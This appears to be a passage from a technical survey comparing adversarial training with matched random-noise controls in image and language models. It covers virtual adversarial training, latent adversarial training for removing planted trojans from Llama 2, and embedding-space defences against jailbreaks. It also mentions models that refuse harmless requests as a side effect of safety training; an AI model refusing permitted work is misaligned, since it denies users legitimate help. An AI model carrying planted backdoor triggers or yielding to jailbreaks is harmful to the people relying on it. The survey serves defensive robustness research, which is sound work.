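An older method has a much cleaner random control. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, look for the change that most alters the model's own prediction, whatever the correct label is. Their method can therefore use unlabelled examples. It adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of D[ p(x), p(x + r) ]

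Here p(x) is the model's label probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The weight update holds p(x) constant, so training moves the prediction at x + r towards the prediction at x.

FGSM can't start from the clean input here, because the divergence has its minimum at r = 0 and its gradient there is zero. For small r it is approximately ½rᵀHr, where H is its Hessian. The worst r points along the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue λ₁, the direction in which the divergence curves most. Miyato and colleagues find it approximately in three steps:

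1. Draw a random direction d.
2. Move a tiny distance along d and compute the gradient of the divergence there, which is approximately proportional to Hd.
3. Rescale that gradient to length ε and use it as r.

Repeating step 2 brings r closer to the worst direction, but one round was enough in their experiments. Their control, random perturbation training, skips step 2 and rescales d itself. At a given ε, both methods produce perturbations of the same length and differ only by one gradient computation.

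In this case both penalties are second-order, which is not true for the ordinary loss. The worst change gives a penalty of ½ε²λ₁, while random changes of the same length give an average of ½ε² · tr(H)/d, where d is now the number of input values. With ten classes, H has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so its trace is at most 9λ₁. The average penalty is therefore at most 9/784, or about 1.1%, of the worst-case penalty on MNIST, and at most 0.3% on CIFAR-10.

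The table gives error rates on clean test images. The networks in the last three rows had labels for only some of the training images and used the rest unlabelled.

| Task | No perturbation | Random perturbation | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
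| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

With all the labels, random noise achieved 57% of the improvement on MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10. Noise does far worse as a defense against attacks, since networks trained on it have practically no accuracy under AutoAttack. For MNIST with all labels, Miyato and colleagues tuned each method separately, so the noise may have had a larger ε than the attack. The test is therefore a fair comparison of tuned methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of direction at a fixed size.

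The adversarial version had its largest advantage with 100 labels. Its error rate also varied much less in that setting, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points across runs, compared with 1.30 for random noise. Miyato and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the random directions, which make the weight updates more variable.

Miyato and colleagues ran a similar control in the earlier paper on text, replacing the attack with Gaussian noise rescaled to a chosen length. They call it a "common misconception" that adversarial training is equivalent to training on noisy examples, and report that every adversarial method beat every random one. In the network trained on noise, "bad" was still among the ten words with embeddings closest to "good", because the embeddings reflected grammar more than sentiment.

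*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) repeated the comparison on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative. The error rate was 6.74% with random noise and 6.12% with adversarial training. When training also used unlabelled reviews, the error rate was 6.44% with random noise and 5.69% with virtual adversarial training. The gaps are consistent but small, and they were measured on unaltered reviews.

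### Latent attacks and random activations

Casper and colleagues tested whether perturbing activations helps with failures that developers have not found. They planted trojans, hidden responses to particular triggers, in each model by adding corrupted examples to its training data. They then trained the model further on clean data with one of three methods: attacks on the input or embeddings, attacks on the activations, or random changes to the activations with the same norm as the activation attacks. They tried several perturbation sizes for each method.

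The tests covered three tasks:

- **Image classification.** A ResNet-50 on ImageNet had eight trojans and faced 18 kinds of attack that were not used in training.
- **Text classification.** A DeBERTa model identified descriptions of injuries, and the tests included misleading passages written by people. Perturbations went into layer 3 of 24.
- **Text generation.** A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had learned both desirable and undesirable text, and further training was meant to make it forget the undesirable part. Perturbations went into layer 4 of 32.

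On images, latent adversarial training gave all of the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness, ahead of both alternatives. On injury descriptions, it did better only where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced. Elsewhere, random noise sometimes matched or beat it.

In Llama 2, latent attacks removed trojans better than embedding attacks on one dataset and worse on the other. Under some settings, all three methods, including random noise, strengthened the trojans. None of the methods used the triggers in training, so the perturbations had no direct connection to the behaviour they were supposed to remove.

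This is one of the fairest comparisons for language models, because the noise matches the attack in both size and location. But Casper and colleagues show the noise results only in charts and don't state the values of ε. The percentages they give compare latent attacks with input or embedding attacks. With latent attacks, the combined measure of clean and robust performance improved 68% more for the unseen image attacks, but only about 1% more for text classification. They also left out jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce text it was trained to refuse.

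Some later work calls random changes "adversarial". *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) proposes "layer-wise adversarial patch training", which adds a normalised random change to the activations of selected layers and trains the model to give its original response. This is noise training by the definitions used here. The paper tests the method on a benchmark built from the same kind of perturbation, so a good score shows resistance to random changes, but not necessarily to the worst one.

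### Better instructions and safer refusals

NEFTune, introduced by Jain and colleagues in 2023, adds noise to embeddings while a model is being trained to follow instructions. Cohen, Simai and Shaham say NEFTune markedly improved average performance, and note that the original work did not analyse worst-case perturbations. Continuous adversarial training, which Xhonneux and colleagues studied in 2024, instead searches for damaging changes to the embeddings. It is called continuous because it searches embedding space without having to choose actual words. It aims to keep a model refusing harmful requests when someone tries to get around its training.

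Even if both methods succeed at their own tasks, we can't conclude which perturbation is better. A model may write better answers to ordinary instructions but remain just as easy to jailbreak, or it may refuse harmful requests reliably but become less helpful, for example by refusing harmless ones too. A fair comparison would use the same model and data, perturb the same layer, tune the size of each perturbation, and measure both answer quality and refusals under attack.

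Safety training also often uses information that random noise lacks. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, each prompt comes with a harmless response y and a harmful one ỹ, and the latent attack maximises

ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), y) − ℓ(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The attack makes the harmless response less likely and the harmful one more likely, and the weight update does the reverse. Noise drawn without regard to the model favours neither response. A useful control would keep this loss and replace only the attack's search with random draws, since dropping the harmful responses too would also change the training signal.

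*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) distinguishes this targeted attack from an untargeted one, which only moves the model away from the desired response. The untargeted form suits failures that nobody can specify in advance and is closer to the objective used for images. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares attacks on the embeddings with attacks on the fourth layer of Llama 2, which tests where to place the perturbation but not whether the search is necessary.

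Embeddings and activations have many dimensions, as images do, so random changes to them should also rarely point in a harmful direction. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the residual stream has 4,096 values per token, so to first order, a random change to one token's values typically affects the loss about 1/64 as much as the worst change of the same length.

The perturbation set matches the real threat less closely in language models than in image models. An attacker can submit any image in the ℓ∞ box, but most points near a prompt's embeddings correspond to no text, and a reworded prompt may lie far outside the perturbation limit. Even a perfect search within that limit would therefore give no guarantee against jailbreaks, and only tests on text can show how much of the protection transfers.

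Random noise can also help at prediction time, as it does in randomized smoothing. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to several copies of a prompt's embeddings and combines the token predictions. This may disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording. As with images, any protection comes from the averaging, so a single prediction doesn't get it.

The compute needed to search for the worst perturbation is still an obstacle for large models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) computes latent attacks on a reduced model that keeps the most important neurons, and trains only a small set of weights for the defence.

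### Perturbing the weights

The same choice arises for changes u to the model's weights θ. Write L(θ) for the average loss over the training examples. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains against the worst small change to the weights, and Gaussian weight noise trains on the average:

- Sharpness-aware minimisation: minimise over θ the quantity max over ‖u‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(θ + u)
- Gaussian weight noise: minimise over θ the quantity E over u ∼ N(0, σ²I) of L(θ + u)

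The same change u applies to all the examples, whereas adversarial training on inputs finds a separate δ for each. In practice, sharpness-aware minimisation estimates the worst u with a single gradient step on each batch, which roughly doubles the computation.

Both methods favour flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights move slightly, but they measure flatness differently. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the second derivatives determine how fast the loss rises. Suppose a model has 10,000 weights, and the loss has a second derivative of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in each of the others. The worst change of length ρ lies along the steep direction and raises the loss by 50ρ². A random change of that length raises it by only about 0.01ρ² on average, and the steep direction accounts for half of that increase.

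The usual goal of perturbing weights is better accuracy on new data, since an attacker who submits inputs can't alter the weights. A flat minimum in weight space doesn't imply that the loss is flat around each input, so a result in favour of either method isn't evidence about which training objective makes a model more resistant to adversarial examples.

*Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2023) combines an average over weights with a maximum over inputs. The method builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the clean loss for differences between predictions on clean and attacked images. It averages that penalty over Gaussian weight noise with σ = 0.01, approximating the average with a Taylor expansion. The paper reports higher clean accuracy and robustness than TRADES alone on several image datasets and networks.

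That comparison is a controlled test of adding weight noise, but not of choosing noise over the worst weight change. Jin and colleagues also tested a version of TRADES that moves the weights in a harmful direction, but they added noise to that move instead of replacing it. A direct comparison would require training one network with each method and either matching the sizes of the changes or tuning them separately. Matching them would take some care, because σ applies to each weight and ρ to the whole change. For example, in a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, noise with σ = 0.01 has a total length of about 33.
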